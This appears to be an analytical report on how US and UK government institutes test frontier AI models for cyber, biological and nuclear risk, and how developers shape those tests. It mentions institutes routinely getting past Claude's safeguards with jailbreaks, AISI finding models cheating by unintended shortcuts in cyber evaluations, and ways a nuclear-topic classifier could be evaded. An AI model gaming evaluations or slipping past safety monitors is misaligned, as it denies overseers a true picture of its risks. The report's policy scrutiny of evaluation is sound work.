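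In 2024 the institute focused on the misuse of models for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, on effects on society such as manipulation, on models that act on their own, and on the strength of safeguards. It chose these areas based on the scale of the possible harm, whether government had special expertise, and whether anyone else was already doing the work. The last criterion gives developers some influence even if they don't seek it. If a company already tests how persuasive its models are, a small institute has a reason to work on something else. If it does, the public relies on the company's own figures.

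A developer can't remove a harm from the institute's list, but it can refuse the access that a particular test needs. It also learns what worries officials, though anyone can learn this in broad terms from the institute's website, and the detailed scenarios often depend on secret information about real attackers.

In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, covered biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and safeguards. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered the same areas except safeguards, probably because the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. OpenAI may not have wanted to avoid a safeguards test, but the version it provided still affected which tests made sense.

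### Tasks, and what to compare them with

The US institute relied on public questions. For cyber skills it used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles that Stanford researchers gathered from hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. For biology it used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The British institute had 47 hacking puzzles, including 15 from a public competition and 32 that its staff and outside experts had written privately.

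Private puzzles have a clear advantage because public ones may have appeared in a model's training data, so a good score on them might only reflect memorization. But public puzzles are fairer to rivals, since a small company in Paris or Seoul can run Cybench on its own model and compare results. It can't do that with the 32 private puzzles, and only companies whose models officials test get any feedback on those.

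These were the cyber results when each model had ten tries at every puzzle:

| Puzzles | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |

The institutes reported o1's score on the apprentice puzzles inconsistently, as 46% in their summary and 36% in the detailed results. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the detailed results give 46% as Claude's score. The same Claude model had scored 36% a month earlier. The British institute counted 14 apprentice puzzles in the first report and 13 in the second, and it may also have adjusted its software in between. Those changes apparently moved Claude's score by ten points, more than the seven-point gap between Claude and the best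 comparison model in the first report. With a hypothetical threshold of 40% on these puzzles, officials would have cleared Claude in November and raised an alarm about it in December.

The comparison models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. They could have tested Google's public models without anyone's permission. The institutes said they wanted to judge each new model against similar models already available. This is reasonable, since a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get adds little risk. But each release then raises the baseline for the next one. If several companies each release a slightly more dangerous model, each can pass as "comparable" to the last. This benefits developers in general,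 including later entrants, while the public bears the risk.

The institutes also had human comparisons, but their quality varied. PhD-level experts had answered the LAB-Bench questions, and Claude did significantly worse than them on three of the five parts. For Cybench, the only human figure was the time the first team took to solve each puzzle in competition, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The institutes called this measure noisy and wanted to collect better human baselines under controlled conditions.

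### Bringing out the model's ability

A language model only writes text, so testers connect it to software that turns the text into actions. The software sends the model a description of the task, runs the command the model proposes on an isolated computer, adds the result to the transcript and prompts the model for another command, until the model finishes or runs out of turns. The model and software together form an agent, and its design can change the score. For example, when the US institute gave Claude a programming tool, the model's answers about DNA and protein sequences improved significantly, but its answers about molecular cloning showed no clear change.

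The institutes tuned their agents particularly to the old and new versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was cautious, because it made the tests more likely to reveal any dangerous abilities that the new model had and its competitors lacked. The institutes acknowledged that it also made the comparison between models uneven.

o1 was less fortunate. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests. The British institute said it could not assess the ceiling of o1's abilities in the time it had.

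Company engineers can contribute more at this stage than at any other, because they have spent months learning how to get the model to perform well. An honest developer will share what it knows, but one that wanted a reassuring result could send a version that performs poorly or withhold a useful prompting method, and testers would find that hard to prove. Nothing in the o1 report suggests that OpenAI did either. Early versions often have bugs, and a company close to a launch has little time to fix them for outside testers.

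In return, the developer gets another assessment of its model from people who tried different methods. It may also learn how rigorously officials test, which would help it predict the next test. A competitor can read about the agent in the published report, but only weeks later and without the chance to ask questions.

### Counting successes

The institutes' main measure for hacking puzzles was Pass@10, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. It counts unreliable success because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, and will try again if it hasn't. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

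US AISI and UK AISI also reported Pass@1 for Cybench, which is the average success rate on a single attempt:

| Model | Developer | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| Older Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 21.0% | 27.5% |

Anthropic's upgraded model beats o1-preview by four points when each model gets one attempt and ties with it when each gets ten. Both measures are valid. The standard errors are about six to eight points, so the four-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better, but it could matter a great deal to a company if a rule depended on it. o1's lead is more convincing than the averages suggest, because it solved every puzzle that any other model solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that no other model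 solved.

Each attempt ended after 100 messages. o1 kept solving puzzles after the other models had levelled off, so a higher limit might have widened its lead. The institutes also spent far less on running the models than a person would have charged for the same work, and they warned that the results might therefore understate the models' abilities. Developers' prices and usage caps affect how much testing an institute can do, although developers don't set these limits.

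Some scoring still needed human judgement. The British institute counted answers as correct when Claude had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format. For o1, experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the puzzles were.

### Who saw the results first

The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with OpenAI before it released o1. They published the first report on 19 November, four weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, and the second on 18 December, 13 days after o1's. Telling the developers first makes sense because it lets them fix problems before launch. The British institute withheld its biology results for both models from the public.

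The most useful private information was probably about safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with public jailbreaks, and the UK institute did so routinely with public and private ones. Anthropic could learn which attacks had worked and train against them, while other companies learned only that such attacks were possible, which they already knew.

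The institutes have good reason not to publish working jailbreaks. In 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for maximum transparency about the aims and methods of evaluations, except for adversarial techniques and sensitive datasets on weapons and cyber attacks. If governments follow that advice, the tested developer will be the only company to benefit from what they withhold.

Anthropic also gained some credibility. It reported in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that both governments had tested the model and that METR had assessed it independently. Readers could not yet check the governments' findings. When the institutes published their report, they wrote that it did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. Companies whose models had not been tested could not make the same announcement, even if their models were just as safe.

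### A simulated company network

By 2026 the best models had solved most of the easier puzzles, and AISI was using a harder test called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four zones, according to The Decoder. The model starts without any passwords and has to steal data from a protected database. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Testers group the steps into nine milestones for scoring, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so even an incomplete attack gives a useful result.

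UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of its first 10 attempts, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

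In a later round of tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%, and six in ten with a rate between about 31% and 83%. The results show that both companies' models can sometimes complete the attack, but they are weak evidence about which is better at it.

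AISI describes the simulation as its own work, although the news report on GPT-5.5 says AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. No developer appears to have written the test, but developers decide which version of a model to supply and when. The version matters because a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates, as AISI noted with the newer Mythos Preview.

Computing power also affects the score. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. In a separate study, AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. Large budgets make thorough tests more expensive, which makes any computing time a developer offers more valuable.

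AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but said it could not be sure how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time response to future simulations. This will probably lower scores, and developers may cite the lower scores as evidence that their models are safe. But attackers will also encounter weakly defended networks, since many small companies and hospitals have nobody watching for intruders at night.

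In July 2026, UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal by a shortcut the testers did not intend, officials also have to decide whether that counts as failure or skill, and the model's developer has an interest in the decision.

### The same questions and the same firms

Developers use many of the same benchmarks as governments. When OpenAI released o1, its safety document included results on LAB-Bench's 108 questions about laboratory protocols, which OpenAI had rewritten without the multiple-choice answers. The US institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 108 questions that autumn. Anthropic included Cybench in its safety tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

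Some outside evaluators also have ties to both developers and governments. METR assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in cooperation with Anthropic while the two governments were testing it, and METR's testing platform runs on British government software. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, ran cyber tests on OpenAI's o3 model before it worked with AISI on the study of token budgets. These choices are sensible because few firms can do the work, but they also mean that a company and a government can get similar advice from the same people.

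An assumption can spread in this way without lobbying. Neither institute's 2024 tests covered social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access. Hacking competitions rarely include it, because it is hard to score automatically. Both institutes openly listed it as a gap. If a developer, a contractor and a government all ran Cybench on a model and got low scores, they would not have three independent findings that the model is a poor hacker, because all three would have used the same 40 puzzles. None of them would have tested whether the model can trick someone into revealing a password.

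Sharing tests also has advantages. The US institute found and fixed bugs in some of the Cybench puzzles, common tests let outsiders compare results, and free benchmarks help companies that have no government agreement. Still, firms and benchmark authors who work closely with leading developers will tend to know those developers' models best, and this will shape what they consider a normal test. None of the reports on these tests contains evidence that a contractor favoured a client.

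### One biology trial, several verdicts

The same small group produced the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial addressed the question that government testers care about, although it was not a government test, and its researchers published their methods in unusual detail.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to use the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters removed, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had committed in advance to judge the trial mainly by whether participants completed three linked tasks that model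 part of the work of producing a virus.

Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%). AI did not help on the main endpoint, but two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial had far too few completions to detect a moderate effect.

Hong and colleagues then used a statistical model to pool the evidence from all five tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the model is right. AI might therefore lower beginners' success rate somewhat or more than double it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and labelled it as post hoc.

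Suppose a government had to decide whether these AI models passed a safety test. The two rules in this table are invented:

| Measure | Best estimate | Upper limit | Alarm if the best estimate is at least 1.4 | Alarm if the upper limit is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint, as observed | 0.79 | 2.62 | Pass | Alarm |
| Same three tasks, statistical model | 1.32 | 2.35 | Pass | Alarm |
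| Typical single task, statistical model | 1.42 | 2.62 | Alarm | Alarm |

Each figure is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. (The two limits of 2.62 match by coincidence.) An official who goes by best estimates would pass the models on two of the three measures, while one who wants to rule out a doubling of success would pass them on none. A third official might go by statistical significance, but would then have to choose which participants to count. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference met that standard.

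A developer who wanted a light rule would reasonably cite the trial's main endpoint, because the researchers had fixed it in advance. A biosecurity campaigner would cite the upper limit of the interval, because being wrong could do enormous harm. Both would be quoting the trial accurately. However, smaller trials have wider intervals, so they would trigger the campaigner's rule more easily. That rule would give developers an incentive to fund large trials, while a rule based on statistical significance would encourage small ones.

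The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped pay for this trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The research organisation Active Site ran it, and a METR researcher was one of two senior authors. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on a ten-person advisory board. The board advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication, so an industry representative had a say in whether the results were released.

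Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and declare no competing interests. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with its design and operations. Government advisers and biosecurity researchers also need such help, and the paper doesn't record what any company suggested. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, one of the outside evaluators, was among the three people who judged whether participants had met the attendance rules. He is also the lead author of a virology benchmark that helped the researchers choose the AI models.

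The trial had strong safeguards that would make its result hard to rig. The researchers registered the main endpoint before the trial started, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who assessed samples did not know who had used AI. After the laboratory work had ended, but before anyone knew which group had done better, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task. The original was too demanding for the small amounts of material that participants had received.

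The choices that made AI look weaker or stronger were also public. Running the models without safety filters made a finding of danger more likely. Giving people only four hours of training in how to use them probably made it less likely, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, especially as models improve. The models they used date from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that governments were testing in late 2026.

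### Methods that governments give away

Governments influence developers' methods in turn. In spring 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for building, running and scoring evaluations, for anyone to use. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, METR built its platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial. Other government institutions also use Inspect, and the US institute rebuilt Cybench on it for the o1 test.

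In June 2026 AISI added the playbook, a guide to its other tools, which covers, for example, how to isolate a dangerous test and how to track calls to companies' models. This partly offsets the advantage of the developers that governments tested first, because a company without an agreement can now run much of the same software as AISI, although it won't have the private tasks or the conversations with officials. The software may also make shared assumptions more common, because evaluators in a hurry will tend to choose tests that are ready to run.

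More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code. METR, an evaluator that works with developers, is among the contributors, so it is helping to write a government's testing tools. This is normal in open-source software, where anyone can examine a change, and it is much more transparent than a technical call between a company and an institute.

Written guidance could have a wider effect. NIST issued its guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft for public comment. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes, including those of Britain and the United States, completed its own guidance for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the network built on the NIST document. The network's guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make results comparable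 and how far to go in elicitation, the choices that changed the scores in 2024. An assumption in the American draft could therefore reach evaluators in ten jurisdictions.

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, including developers, and the companies with their own evaluation teams have the most to say. Wagner's account of information capture applies here, since a small charity is unlikely to match the volume or detail of their comments. But comments on a public draft are easier to trace than advice given during a test. A researcher could compare the draft with the final text to see which changes followed which company's comments, and whether NIST adopted each change because it was right or because nobody had argued against it.

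Developers also take part less formally. Industry leaders and civil society groups joined the network's July meeting in Seoul. On 5 May 2026, the day CAISI announced its agreement with Microsoft, AISI announced a partnership with the company on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. In October AISI published a plan to develop technical best practice for frontier developers with industry and others. A company that helps write such practices will understand them early and will probably adjust its own methods before rivals read the published version.

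## Nuclear and biological tests built with US national laboratories

Anyone can download the British institute's testing software or comment on a NIST draft, but the people who know the right answers to a test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon are not free to share them. US law treats most nuclear weapon design information as secret, no matter who produces it. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no access to secret documents. Officials dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. An AI developer that wrote a detailed answer key for a bomb-design test might therefore create a secret document.

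The developer's engineers know the model better than the national laboratories' scientists, who did not train it. But the engineers lack the scientists' secret information and find it hard to tell a wrong answer in expert language from a right one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which draws on workshops the industry body held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reports that without secret information, developers struggle to work out how harm might come about, design tests and set meaningful thresholds.

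Secrecy matters less in biology, where textbooks and journals describe most of the methods. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, while biological work needs only common equipment. Skill is one of the main barriers for beginners. The national laboratories' special contribution to nuclear tests is therefore secret knowledge, and for biological tests it is a place where beginners can try the work while experts watch.

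### How a test can cross the boundary

The most direct solution is for the developer to install the model on a classified network, where officials with clearance question it and release only a general verdict. The developer then knows whether the model has a problem but may not know which answers caused it, which makes the problem hard to fix.

Officials can also give developers a list of signs that a conversation is dangerous without explaining the reasons. Similarly, a bank can tell its counter staff to report any customer who asks about both the cash deliveries and the back door, without telling them the door's weakness. Officials can share test questions this way too, keeping the answers and telling the developer only which questions should raise an alarm.

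But a list of signs can itself reveal a secret, for example by naming a material whose importance is classified. Officials presumably leave the most revealing signs off any list they share, so a filter built from it will have gaps that the developer can't see, and officials can't tell the developer what they are.

### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, leads federal testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *AI* page. Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with NNSA and the national laboratories on these evaluations.

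NNSA staff began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and came to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The joint British and American report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published during the pilot, did not cover nuclear risk, so the public had no government finding on the subject.

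After a year of red-teaming, the two sides moved from finding problems to building a safeguard. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from the red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.
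3. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels it expected.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts solved a problem for both sides, because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

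Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reported that it was 96% accurate. Anthropic gave the overall accuracy as 96.2%, with the classifier catching 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raising no false alarms on benign ones. NNSA confirmed that the labels were right, but Anthropic wrote the prompts, ran the test and reported all of these figures. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final score came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

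### What 96% accuracy is worth

The published figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous, if the classifier raised no false alarms. It missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%). A test of 300 prompts would have had roughly 220 dangerous ones, of which the classifier would have missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 benign ones.

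Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that the classifier won't flag harmless conversations. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. This uncertainty matters in real use because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student, a patient or someone following the news. In a hypothetical month with 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics, ten of them dangerous, a false-alarm rate that high would flag almost 4,000 harmless ones.

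| True false-alarm rate | Dangerous conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 or 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 9 or 10 | about 3,700 | 0.3% |

Anthropic's test results are consistent with every row of the table. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on this hypothetical traffic while catching nobody.

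In live use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic says that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. This is a sensible fix, but the company has not given a false-alarm rate for live use. It says the classifier is experimental and monitors only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

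Anthropic's example of a successful detection involved its own red-teamers, who typed deliberately alarming prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. This is fair evidence that the system was on and worked, but weaker evidence that it would catch a careful spy trying to sound like a student.

In this project, officials had more control over what counted as dangerous than they have in most AI testing, because NNSA wrote the indicators and checked the labels. Anthropic influenced almost everything after that. It built the filter, wrote the test and decides how much of its traffic to run through the filter.

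### An offer to other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. It hoped the partnership would serve as a "blueprint", and its spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers as a possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work. It also mentioned removing certain information from models and limiting public access to sensitive information. It did not report that any other member had adopted the classifier, and it said there was substantial uncertainty about what further measures were needed and which industry should take them.

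An attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so the forum suggested that strengthening the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do. This would shift much of the work from AI companies to nuclear plant operators, which would benefit an industry body whose members make the models. But the argument is sound, and the nuclear security experts the forum consulted stressed the same obstacle. The forum's workshops were also about theft and sabotage at civilian sites, and participants had set weapons design aside because they could not make progress on it without classified information.

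Secrecy therefore shaped the industry's agenda without anyone lobbying for it. The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop shared evaluation methods that use no sensitive or classified information, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says it will publish related material only after expert review. Many companies will be able to use these tests, but the tests cannot show whether a model has learned secret information about nuclear weapons.

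### OpenAI's experiment at Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of whether AI could help people do practical biology. OpenAI had tested earlier models mostly on written answers (OpenAI, 2024), but someone can describe a laboratory technique correctly and still fail to carry it out. The study would use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A user could show GPT-4o the equipment through a camera and ask what to do next.

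The partners described the participants differently. OpenAI promised to test both experts and novices. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote of "experts' abilities", while Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described the first experiment as help for someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology. The results did appear, in December 2025, seventeen months after the announcement, and the study had become a much smaller one:

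| | Announced in July 2024 | Reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experts and novices | 10 Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience |
| Model | GPT-4o, with voice and vision | ChatGPT o1, through text |
| Tasks | Might include altering, growing and separating cells | Altering bacteria so that they make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin |
| Purpose | To measure how much the model helps both groups | To find out whether such a measurement is feasible |

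The model was changed because volunteers in early trials found the voice and video distracting and used text instead, and because the earlier model kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. With o1 this error seemed to stop, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly assigned five people to use o1 and the internet and five to use the internet without AI. The task took about three days. Participants had two attempts, and a specialist helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers then used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check whether the bacteria had made the protein.

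| Measure of success | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed at the end | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 group did better on every measure, but by only one or two people. If o1 had made no difference, chance alone would give that group a lead at least this large about 26% of the time in the first row and half the time in each of the other rows. The researchers say the study was too small for statistically significant results, and that its results are only consistent with uplift. They also found the task too easy to show much, because most people without AI completed it with some help.

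Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less careful in public five months before the paper, when its *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills for beneficial and malicious purposes. Ten participants are too few to support that claim. The overstatement doesn't obviously favour OpenAI, since it makes the company's product look both more useful and more dangerous.

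OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, and two of its staff appear in the paper's acknowledgments. Los Alamos, where all four authors work, paid for the study from its own research fund. On the published evidence, OpenAI did not pay for a result, but it did have a say in the study's purpose, because it announced that the study would follow OpenAI's own safety framework.

The study's advice on method may matter more than its numerical results. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how people use the AI and where they go wrong. They also think uplift studies are too slow to run for every new model. They suggest running one or a few large studies to learn where uplift happens, then turning the findings into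 automated tests.

This is reasonable advice for researchers who want to understand how AI helps beginners, but officials deciding whether a model has passed a risk threshold need a yes or a no. The researchers recognise this, and write that nobody currently uses such studies for a single go or no-go decision. If that changes, a detailed description of ten volunteers will be easy to dispute. Hong and colleagues, who ran a far larger trial, describe the earlier hands-on studies as pilots or very short.

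### When the tester is also a customer

Los Alamos was an OpenAI customer by the time it published. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Planned uses included reducing the risk of nuclear war, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would review some uses and advise on safety. By August, Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025).

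Anthropic's nuclear work also had a commercial side. In 2024, Axios put the red-teaming in the context of a race for government contracts, and in 2025 it described the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Safety testing gave the company practice running its model on secure systems, which later customers would want.

A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its daily work has some reason to avoid conflict with that company, but daily use also gives its scientists far more experience with the model than a short test would. There is no sign that the Venado deal affected the biology paper, whose authors declared the access OpenAI had given them and no other conflicts of interest. Readers of a future Los Alamos evaluation of an OpenAI model should still know that the laboratory uses it.

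### The TRAINS Taskforce

In October 2024 President Biden ordered the Energy Department to try to develop, within 120 days, a way to rapidly test AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. The department was to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in coordination with the US AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency. The institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November.

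The founding members of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce included the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Pacific Northwest was one of those laboratories, according to its *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chairs the taskforce. Members develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming in nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military fields. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

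NIST lists no AI company among the members of the TRAINS taskforce, so the government can use it to pool secret knowledge and agree on what counts as dangerous without a developer present. The taskforce could also spread testing habits formed on one developer's model to tests of another's. When TRAINS began, NNSA had been red-teaming Claude for seven months, and its staff would naturally draw on that experience when advising colleagues on how to test another company's model. If Claude has unusual weaknesses, tests designed around them may miss those of a competitor's model.

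CAISI's 2026 agreements allow classified testing, so later partners should be able to get the kind of examination Anthropic got first. NIST says that evaluators from across government "may participate" in the tests, but it doesn't name any national laboratory or give any classified results. Outsiders can't tell whether NNSA has examined models from all five companies with agreements or only Anthropic's.

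### Other developers and open-weight models

Published accounts of weapons-related testing by the national laboratories in 2025 and 2026 are about Anthropic and OpenAI. No public report describes a similar test of a model from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, or of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Such tests may well have taken place in secret.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a more open testbed for the energy sector, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, and launched it with an Energy Department office in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Electricity companies, grid operators and others can upload a model, attack it, and measure how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated. They can also directly compare models from different developers. Because users must upload a copy of the model,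 the testbed seems to suit open-weight models best. It tests whether a model is secure enough to use in the energy sector, and would not show whether the model could help design a weapon.

Anthropic's classifier works because conversations with Claude pass through systems that the company controls. Developers can't monitor an open-weight model this way once someone downloads it and runs it on a private computer. Removing dangerous information from the training data could work for such models, but the Frontier Model Forum calls the method's effectiveness an open research question.

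### A template or a public good

A suspicious reader could conclude that the first partner's product is becoming the template for everyone. Anthropic itself used the word "blueprint", and NNSA's indicators came out of red-teaming Claude. If officials required such a classifier, companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply fairly cheaply, but developers of open-weight models could not comply in the same way. Anthropic would also have an advantage over newcomers because it already has a working system and an established relationship with NNSA.

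On a charitable reading, NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear safeguard the public needed, and few other companies were willing to help. Nobody outside government could have written the indicators, and Anthropic offered the method to its competitors. On this view, without their collaboration there would have been no safeguard of this kind in 2024.

The charitable reading fits the evidence better so far. The classifier is still voluntary, there is no public sign that a competitor has adopted it, and the industry's forum treats it as one option among several. The commercial advantage of going first has also proved fragile. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that Claude was once the only AI tool allowed in classified settings. This must mean the Pentagon's own settings, since Los Alamos was already running OpenAI's models. By May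 2026, Anthropic was out of favour and the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

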